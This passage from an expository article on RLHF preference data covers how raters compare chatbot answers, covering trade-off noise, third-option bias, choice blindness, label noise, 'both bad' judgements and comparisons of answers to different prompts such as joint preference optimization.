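Here $v_x$ and $v_y$ are the values of the options, and $d(x, y)$ adds up the differences between them on every feature, ignoring which option each difference favours. $G$ rises with the ratio. The ratio reaches its maximum of 1 when $x$ is at least as good as $y$ on every feature and better on at least one, because choosing $x$ then involves no trade-off.

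Suppose answer B is better than answer A by 1 point overall. In one case, B is a copy of A with a single correction. In another, B is 4 points better on accuracy but 3 points worse on brevity.

| | Overall lead | Distance | Ratio | Bradley-Terry | With trade-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected copy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 73% | 95% |
| Different answer | 1 | 7 | 0.14 | 73% | 56% |

The last column assumes that $G$ is a straight line and that raters make a careless mistake 5% of the time when one answer is plainly better. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to those percentages would give estimated gaps of 2.9 and 0.26, although both true gaps are 1. Labels on edited pairs can therefore be very consistent and still make a correction look more valuable than it is.

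Sharing a prompt removes the differences between topics, so comparisons should be less noisy for the same gap in quality. They can still be hard, because two answers to the pension question may recommend opposite things for different reasons. Two samples from one model may be very similar and also nearly equal in quality. If the quality gap and the distance between the outputs both halve, their ratio stays the same, so the comparison should be no easier.

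Shubatt and Yang tested the idea on choices between lotteries, delayed payments, and products with several features. When people saw the same problem more than once, they were 15 percentage points more likely to choose inconsistently on the problems with the hardest trade-offs than on those with the easiest. The experiments didn't use written answers, which don't come with a list of features and may be harder to compare.

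### Adding a third answer

In Shubatt and Yang's model, difficult trade-offs make choices between two options noisy, but the better option still wins more than half the time. A third option can bias the choice. Suppose a rater can't decide between a brief pension answer and a thorough one, and then sees a worse version of the thorough answer. The thorough answer clearly beats its worse version, and that may make it look better than the brief answer too. Raters who rank four to nine responses, as OpenAI's did for InstructGPT, are more exposed to this bias than raters who see only two.

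Third options also cause trouble for reward models. When raters pick a favourite from a longer list, developers commonly extend the Bradley-Terry model to

$$P(i \text{ from } S) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{r_j}},$$

where $S$ is the set of responses on offer. This formula implies independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that adding a response never changes the odds between the others.

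*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with guesses about someone's favourite pet. If half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, "dog" and "cat" each win 50% of the time. Adding "feline" should split the cat lovers' votes and leave "dog" at 50%. But if all three words have equal scores, the formula predicts that each will win a third of the time.

One experiment used the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", with concise answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. GPT-4 also simulated the raters, and picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time. When each query had one answer from each model, the reward model correctly learned to favour the informative answers. When each query had one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, it learned to favour the concise ones, and its accuracy on new pairs fell below 50%.

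With three similar GPT-4 answers on the list, each was chosen only about 23% of the time, compared with 30% for the GPT-3.5 answer. No people took part, but human raters who cared only about style would split their choices the same way.

Showing only two answers avoids this problem. Splitting a full ranking into pairs can also avoid it, because each informative answer then beats the concise one about 70% of the time.

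### Do raters have a preference to report?

Raters may also form a preference only when someone asks for one. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between chatbot replies and then explain some of their choices. For four of each person's 20 pairs, the explanation page presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants did not point out the switch in 91% of the 200 cases.

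One participant had chosen a reply explaining why people associate Lucifer with the planet Venus. The other reply said that Lucifer is a planet, and after the switch, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The 91% doesn't mean that the original choices were arbitrary. Wu also checked which reply each explanation described.

| What participants did after a switch | Share of cases |
|---|---|
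| Pointed out the switch | 9% |
| Described the reply they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Described the reply on the page | 21% |
| Gave a reason too vague to trace | 35.5% |

In about a third of cases, participants remembered something about the reply they had chosen, even though they raised no objection. Some may have assumed that the website had made a mistake. The page also showed only one reply, so they couldn't compare the two again. The experiment gives more reason to doubt explanations written after a choice than to doubt the choices themselves. Writing reasons beforehand may be more useful. In Hodges's experiments, people who listed reasons before rating two options were less affected by the order of the options.

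Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check whether raters have stable views before deciding how to combine their labels. They distinguish preferences that people form on the spot from "non-attitudes", which are answers from people who have no view. In the PRISM dataset, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In a second dataset, someone rated two requests for help sabotaging a reactor at 100 and 0 for harm, although the requests differed mainly in wording.

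Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of 44 inconsistent repeat ratings in PRISM as non-attitudes. They selected those 44 cases because the ratings differed by at least 15 points, so the proportion doesn't estimate how common non-attitudes are. The data are also ratings, not choices between two outputs. Someone with no fixed idea of what a 50 means can still prefer one greeting to another, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

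Their more worrying result is that less consistent raters gave lower harm ratings, by about 13 points on average. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Purely random inconsistency should not push ratings in one direction. However, someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which might explain part of the link. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these raters would produce a better reward model.

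### How much signal survives

Labels can be useful even if many of them are unreliable. Suppose a response should win 73% of comparisons, but a random 20% of the labels are reversed. It will then win 64%. The estimated gap in log-odds shrinks from 1 to 0.57, but the better response still wins most comparisons. A developer would need about 2.8 times as many labels to detect its lead with the same confidence.

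Participants in Wu's experiment agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56.1% of the time, but individual labels can be right more often than that. If every pair is equally hard and each label independently has the same chance of being right, 56.1% agreement implies that each label is right about 67% of the time. The majority of nine such raters would be right about 87% of the time.

In Wu's tests, reward models were similarly robust. Reversing a random 30% of the training labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 4.5 percentage points. But a small fall in accuracy can accompany a large loss of signal, because the gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses shrank much more. For the smaller model, the gap halved when about 16% of labels were wrong, and for the larger one, when about 33% were.

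Which pairs are mislabelled also matters. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, the signal nearly disappeared, but reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Real raters are more likely to make mistakes on close pairs.

Collecting more labels helps only if raters don't all make the same mistake. If every rater believes that a lump sum is tax-free, nine of them will be as wrong as one. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who chooses A over B in 75% of settings has a weak preference worth learning from. They are concerned about choices that depend on wording or order, and about answers from people who have no preference. A developer can look for both by showing some raters the same pair again later in reverse order.

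### Recording that both answers are bad

A developer who wants to learn about shared faults can let raters mark both answers as bad. Wang and colleagues gave raters the option "Neither response is valid" for pairs so poor that picking a winner was pointless. But they left those judgements out of the preference data, so the training labels didn't record the shared faults.

Instead of discarding such judgements, a developer could use them to set a score $t$ for a barely acceptable answer. A rater who prefers A but says that both are bad is reporting that A beats B and that both fall below $t$. The training loss could then include

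$$-\log \sigma(t - r_A) - \log \sigma(t - r_B).$$

In the pension example, scores of −1 and −2 fit the choice between A and B as well as scores of 2 and 1 do. With $t = 0$, the added loss is 0.44 for the negative scores and 3.44 for the positive ones, so training favours the negative scores, which reflect the error. If $t$ is the same for every prompt, these labels also help determine the context offset.

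Some raters are stricter than others, so the threshold for choosing "both bad" will vary between them. The option therefore brings back a problem that choosing between two answers avoids. The developer can reduce this problem by having several people judge each pair and estimating a separate threshold for each person.

Scoring each response separately records more information than choosing between them. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) had raters see two responses and score each, and told them that both might be poor and that they should expect equal scores. But when raters see both responses together, each score partly depends on the other response. A mediocre answer may get a 4 beside a terrible one and a 2 beside an excellent one.

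Evidence from automatic judges is mixed on whether seeing a second response makes ratings more accurate. In *MENLO* (2025), language models graded responses better when they saw both than when they saw one with a detailed rubric, and the second response helped more than adding graded examples. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found no significant difference in agreement between choosing from a pair and scoring each response alone. Neither result shows how seeing a second response affects people's ratings.

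A developer can collect choices for most pairs and have other raters score a sample of the answers, each on its own. As with the CD players, those raters need to know what good and bad answers look like, so the developer should give them an example for each score. They also need time and sources to check facts. Some of the raters should be pension specialists, because a rater who doesn't know the tax rule won't catch the false claim about lump sums, even with a rating scale or a "both bad" button.

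## The case for comparing answers to different prompts

Cross-prompt comparisons can show how the answers to one prompt compare with the answers to another, which matched pairs leave out. Some researchers argue that these comparisons also help a reward model rank answers to the same prompt.

### Larger gaps, fewer mistakes

Sun and colleagues point out that the theory of reward models doesn't require two responses to share a prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula accepts any two scores, just as any two chess players can play each other. They also prove that a neural network trained on enough labels will recover the true differences in score, and the proof doesn't rely on a shared prompt.

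They also give a reason to prefer different prompts. They assume that a rater picks the response with the higher true score with probability

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,|r_1 - r_2|\big),$$

where $\beta$ now stands for the rater's skill. A rater with a $\beta$ of zero is guessing, and one with a very high $\beta$ is almost never wrong. Any rater makes the most mistakes when the two scores are close. Scores for different prompts tend to be further apart, because the prompts' average scores differ as well as the responses.

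If scores follow a bell curve, the share of correct labels depends only on $\beta^2$ times the variance of the difference between the two scores.

| $\beta^2$ × variance of the difference | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% |
| 2 | 72.5% |
| 4 | 77.8% |
| 10 | 84.3% |

(Sun and colleagues print these percentages against $\beta^2\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single score. But the percentages fit the variance of the difference, which is twice as large.)

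For example, let $\beta$ be 1, let the scores of responses to any one prompt have a variance of 1, and let the prompts' average scores have a variance of 4. The difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, and 72.5% of labels are correct. For responses to different prompts, the variance is 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 10, and 84.3% of labels are correct. Sun and colleagues prove that cross-prompt labels are at least as accurate on average as same-prompt labels under fairly general conditions. The scores must have a symmetric distribution with a single peak, and raters' accuracy must rise with the score difference at a diminishing rate.

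### Correct about what?

A "correct" label here favours the response with the higher total score, including the context offset. In the example, the prompts account for 8 of the 10 units of variance, so only 20% comes from the responses. If the developer wants to know which response was better by the standards of its own prompt, about 63% of the cross-prompt labels favour the right response, compared with 72.5% of the matched ones.

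Even a correct label may not be very informative. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, observe that a chess match between a world champion and a beginner reveals little about either player's ability. They measure the information in a label with a standard statistical formula. For a single feature it is $d^2 p(1-p)$, where $d$ is the difference between the two responses on that feature and $p$ is the probability that the first one wins. If each unit of the feature adds 1 to the score, the results are:

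| Difference | Better response wins | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.06 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.42 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.09 |

When the difference is 6, the label is almost always correct but contains much less information than when the difference is 2. Sun and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their own theory and advise comparing responses with fairly close scores. This advice is hard to reconcile with recommending cross-prompt comparisons because they widen the gaps between scores.

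### Better reward models from simulated raters

Sun and colleagues nevertheless found that cross-prompt labels produced better reward models. Their experiment used six language models (three open models and a fine-tuned version of each) and prompts from the helpful and harmless parts of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. They trained some reward models on 40,000 labeled pairs of responses to the same prompt, and others on 40,000 labeled pairs of responses to randomly chosen prompts. Each reward model then picked the best of 500 responses to each new prompt. The models trained on cross-prompt labels picked better responses, and the result held on two other datasets.

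Best-of-500 selection compares only responses to the same prompt, so a reward model can't improve the result by predicting which prompts have good answers. The gain must have come from better rankings within prompts.

Much of the advantage of cross-prompt labels depended on how similar the matched responses were. In one test, the researchers scored ten responses to each prompt and paired the two in the middle of the ranking. Reward models trained on these matched pairs often failed to improve on the original language model, while cross-prompt labels helped substantially. When the researchers instead paired the best and worst of the ten, cross-prompt labels had much less of an advantage, though they did no obvious harm.

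Randomly chosen pairs had average score gaps close to those of the middle-ranked pairs. Sun and colleagues conclude that ordinary datasets probably lack variety in the same way. A developer could also collect more varied responses to each prompt, for instance from several models.

These experiments used a simulated rater instead of people. An existing reward model scored every response, and the formula for rater accuracy converted each difference in score into a label, with occasional mistakes. Existing reward models also graded the final selections. The simulated rater therefore had a single scale for answers to all prompts, and could compare an answer about geography with one about tax as easily as it could compare two answers about tax. The main dispute is whether people can do the same.

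Shen and colleagues also used a reward model to label pairs, and they tested eight ways of choosing which pairs to label. In most cases, choosing from cross-prompt pairs made learning more efficient, as measured by rankings within each test prompt and by best-of-500 selection. The largest gain came from picking pairs whose answers the current reward model scores most nearly equal. This is probably because evenly matched answers to the same prompt are often near copies, while those to different prompts can differ in many ways.

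### Why differences between prompts can help

The effect of cross-prompt comparisons on rankings within a prompt depends largely on why some prompts have higher scores than others. Tax questions might score low only because answers to them contain more errors, with each error lowering the score by the same amount on any topic. A tax answer and a geography answer would then usually differ a lot in their number of errors, so comparing them would help a reward model learn how much errors matter. But if tax questions score low because raters find tax dull, most of the difference between the two answers' scores comes from the topic, and the model has to separate the effect of the topic from the effect of errors.

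The table below applies the information formula to both cases, again with a variance of 4 between prompt averages. It shows how many matched labels one cross-prompt label is worth for estimating how much an error lowers an answer's value.

| Why prompts differ in score | Responses to one prompt vary (variance 1) | Responses to one prompt are nearly alike (variance 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of errors | 1.2 | 5.8 |
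| Raters' interest in the topic | 0.65 | 0.5 |

The first row resembles the results of Sun and colleagues, who found a large gain when responses to a prompt are similar and a small one when they vary. This suggests that in their data, much of what separated high-scoring prompts from low-scoring ones also separated good responses from bad ones. The harmlessness prompts are a plausible example, since harmful content could lower a response's score whichever response it is compared with. On a dataset like the second row, the same number of matched labels would be more useful.

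Shen and colleagues state that comparing responses to different prompts can help a model learn what makes a response good if this changes only gradually from one prompt to the next. If it changes abruptly, a score learned on one prompt may be useless on another.

### What happened when people compared across prompts

For *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024, final version 2025), Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues collected 2,000 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts and of replies to requests for help. Two people judged each comparison. In some comparisons both responses answered the same prompt, and in others each answered a different one. Raters could call the two responses equal.

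| Agreement between two people | Same prompt | Different prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 69% | 62% |
| Requests for help | 70.1% | 68.8% |

The paper's text gives the average agreement on different prompts as 68%, but the two figures in its table average 65.4%. If the comparisons were divided equally among the four groups, the 7-point fall in agreement on summaries is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 1.3-point fall on requests for help could easily be.

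If cross-prompt labels were more accurate, two raters should also agree more often. In the example with variances of 1 and 4, agreement would rise from 64% to 78%. In this study, agreement fell or at best stayed the same. Some raters may have tried to adjust for each prompt's difficulty, which would shrink the offsets and remove the expected gain in accuracy. A fall below the matched level suggests that comparing across prompts is also harder in itself. Shubatt and Yang's work on trade-offs would predict this, because answers to different prompts differ in more ways.

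Raters could still make these comparisons. Bansal and colleagues looked at cases where both responses had won, or both had lost, against another answer to their own prompts. In 71% of those cases, the cross-prompt comparison produced a winner. (That figure averages people's choices with those of ChatGPT, and counts ChatGPT as undecided if its choice changed when the two responses swapped places.)

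In one such case, one prompt came from an owner whose dog was scratching but had no fleas, and the other from a user who wanted a chili recipe. The rater compared two replies that had each lost to another reply to the same prompt. The dog owner's reply suggested dry skin and a bath, while the chili reply claimed to have no experience in cooking. The rater preferred the reply about the dog because it at least answered the question. The matched labels had marked both replies simply as rejected, although one was much more useful.

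Comparing answers to different prompts is useful when every answer to one prompt has the same fault. For example, every answer to a pension question might wrongly say that a lump sum is tax-free. An informed rater might prefer "Canberra", a correct answer to a question about Australia's capital, to any of them, but the label alone would not show that the error was the reason.

Bansal and colleagues were more surprised by the results of comparing a response that had won on its own prompt with one that had lost on a different prompt. Raters did not prefer the earlier winner in 48% of these comparisons. They chose the earlier loser in 19% and called a tie in 28%. Bansal and colleagues conclude that which response people prefer depends on the comparison.

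Such reversals can occur even when a rater is perfectly consistent. If two answers to one prompt have scores of 5 and 4, and two answers to another have scores of 2 and 1, the rater will reject the 4 and the 1 when comparing answers to the same prompt. But the rater will prefer the rejected 4 to the chosen 2 when comparing answers across prompts.

Some reversals would occur even if the prompts had equal averages. If all four scores are drawn at random from the same distribution, both scores on one prompt will be below both scores on the other in a third of cases. In half of those cases, the chosen response comes from the lower-scoring pair, so the rejected response would win one in six comparisons overall. If prompt averages varied as much as in the earlier example, the rate would be about 36%. In the study, rejected responses won roughly a quarter of the comparisons that had a winner, so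 ordinary differences in score could account for all the reversals.

### Training a language model on these labels

Ordinary DPO can't use cross-prompt labels because it relies on the sum $Z(x)$ cancelling. Bansal and colleagues propose joint preference optimization, or JPO, which avoids that sum by scoring the probability of the prompt and response together. With $\beta$ once more as the training penalty, the score is

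$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}.$$

The first term is DPO's score for the response. The second depends only on the prompt, so it acts as a context offset. It cancels when both responses share a prompt, and JPO then reduces to DPO. When the prompts differ, training can fit a label partly by making the preferred response's prompt more probable, which doesn't improve the answer.

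They trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, with several methods, then compared its answers on 500 new prompts with the reference answers in each dataset.

| Win rate against reference answers | Summaries | Requests for help |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 43.8% | 57.4% |
| DPO | 67.7% | 71.7% |
| KTO | 71.4% | 71.5% |
| JPO | 72.9% | 75.0% |

JPO had an advantage over DPO because it used about twice as many labels, adding cross-prompt labels to the matched ones. But when JPO used a half-and-half mix with the same total number of labels as DPO, it still won 71.9% of comparisons on summaries. With cross-prompt labels alone it won 71.7%, and almost all the improvement came from the first 4,000 labels.

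ChatGPT both supplied the training labels and judged the results, so the gains show that a model can learn ChatGPT's preferences from cross-prompt comparisons. People might not see the same improvement. The gains don't contradict the lower agreement between human raters, because the training used none of the human labels.

For a broader test on AlpacaEval 2, Bansal and colleagues built cross-prompt labels from an existing dataset instead of collecting new ones. They paired the chosen response to one prompt with the rejected response to another and treated the chosen one as the winner. JPO's length-adjusted win rate was 1.8 points higher than DPO's. However, in their own comparisons of such pairs, the chosen response was preferred only 52% of the time, so many of these labels were probably wrong.

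Cross-prompt comparisons have a practical advantage because they need only one response per prompt. A developer with 10,000 prompts and one response to each can form nearly 50 million cross-prompt pairs but no same-prompt pairs. Bansal and colleagues suggest this could help in languages with few available responses.

Bansal and colleagues also accept that some comparisons make little sense. A reply to "how to cook fried rice?" should be helpful, while a reply to someone who wants to steal a neighbour's wifi should perhaps refuse. Raters may then favour one kind of reply regardless of its quality. They suggest pairing only prompts that are reasonably similar. Comparing answers to two different tax questions, for example, would still link the scores for the two questions, and raters could judge both answers by much the same standard.

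### Putting separate scales on one

Researchers who study image and video quality have more experience with this problem. They usually ask viewers to compare versions of the same video, which produces a separate scale for each video. In *The Relation Between MOS and Pairwise Comparisons* (Zerman, Hulusic and colleagues, 2018), viewers compared 60 compressed versions of five videos. Other viewers rated the versions from 0 to 100, which let the researchers check the scales against a common standard.

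Each scale gave the uncompressed original a score of zero, and a gap of one point meant that 75% of viewers would prefer the better version. With matched comparisons alone, one point corresponded to 5.6 rating points for one video and 9.4 for another. The researchers then had 15 viewers compare versions of different videos in 80 pairs. Adding these comparisons narrowed the range to 6.5 to 8.4 rating points and raised the correlation between the pairwise scores and the ratings across all five videos from 0.925 to 0.979. The matched comparisons already included 90 additional pairs, collected to make the test fair, so the improvement was not just the effect of extra data.

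Zerman, Valenzise and Smolic (2019), in *Analysing the Impact of Cross-Content Pairs on Pairwise Comparison Scaling*, studied the best mix of matched and cross-content pairs for a fixed number of comparisons. They drew random subsets of the comparisons from this dataset and from one on three-dimensional video. Accuracy was highest when about 15% of the pairs were cross-content in the first dataset and 22% in the second, and they recommend about 20%. Matched pairs were more important, however. The scores were unreliable until each version had about four or five matched comparisons, and in the first dataset, 100 extra cross-content pairs stabilised the scores only as much as about 13 extra matched ones.

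The optimal share may be quite different for chatbot answers. In 2018, the researchers asked viewers to judge only one visible quality, compression artefacts. Blur means much the same in a video of hurdlers as in one of a market, but "helpful" means different things for a poem and a tax question. One dataset also had only five videos, and the other had two. Linking five scales takes at least four cross-content pairs, while linking 40,000 prompts would take at least 39,999. Fewer can be enough for a reward model, provided it generalises correctly.

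Other researchers use ratings to link their scales instead. *LEHA-CVQAD* (2025), a dataset of compressed videos, includes ratings as well as matched comparisons because scores from the comparisons can't be compared across source videos. *DISRQAD* (2026), a dataset of images enlarged by AI models, began with a pilot study of 50 outputs in which ratings and pairwise scores agreed fairly closely. The full dataset has only ratings, at least 13 per image.

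### Thumbs up and thumbs down

Many chatbots let users rate a single answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down. These ratings implicitly compare answers to different prompts, because a thumbs up for one answer and a thumbs down for another are evidence that the first has the higher score.

A simple model sets the chance of a thumbs up at $\sigma(r - t)$, where $t$ is the score at which the user is equally likely to choose either button. The context offset doesn't cancel, so this feedback can help a developer find prompts that a chatbot answers badly. But the offset can also make a worse system look better. In the earlier example with an easy prompt and a hard one, system B was 1 point better than system A, and the easy prompt added 2 points. If $t$ is 1, A gets a thumbs up 73% of the time on the easy prompt, while B gets one only 50% of the time on the hard prompt. Assigning users to systems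 at random solves this. If each system got equal numbers of easy and hard prompts, B would get a thumbs up 69% of the time and A 50%.

Unpaired feedback also reintroduces differences in strictness between users, since each has a different value of $t$. Users who choose to press a button may be unusually pleased or annoyed.

A developer can also train on matched labels without using the pairing. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether each response had won or lost, without showing it the opponent, and used the classifier's output as a reward score. In their simulations, this usually worked better than the Bradley-Terry model when many labels were wrong, but the Bradley-Terry model did better when fewer than 10% were.

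A win is still not the same as a thumbs up. If two answers to one prompt score 5 and 4, and two answers to another score 2 and 1, the classifier learns that the 4 lost and the 2 won, although a user would be more likely to approve of the 4. Each prompt contributes one win and one loss, so the labels don't show which prompt has better answers. Thumbs up and thumbs down labels can show this, because a user can approve of every answer to an easy prompt.

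### Choosing a design

Matched pairs are the natural choice for finding out which of two systems is better, and a sensible default for training a chatbot that has to answer whatever it receives. If the responses to each prompt are nearly identical, the developer could first try to get more varied ones. Cross-prompt labels are worth testing if that fails, or if there is only one response per prompt.

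The developer can test comparisons across prompts on a small scale by having people label a few hundred pairs of answers to the same prompt and a few hundred pairs of answers to different prompts. The developer would then train one reward model on each set and check which better predicts a separate set of human choices between answers to the same prompt. That would show whether the gains found with simulated raters also appear with human raters.

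Developers need ratings, unpaired feedback or some cross-prompt comparisons to make decisions that involve several prompts, such as setting a minimum score for showing an answer or deciding which topics need more work. Ratings are probably easiest when the developer can describe what each grade means. Comparing answers to similar prompts may work better when raters can tell which answer is better but would struggle to grade either one.

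Raters who compare answers to different prompts also need to know whether to make allowances for difficulty. A developer who wants to know how well a model answers hard questions might ask them to give credit for a decent attempt. If the developer will use the scores to choose which answers users see, raters should make no such allowance, because an answer about pensions that gets a tax rule wrong can cost someone money however hard the question was.
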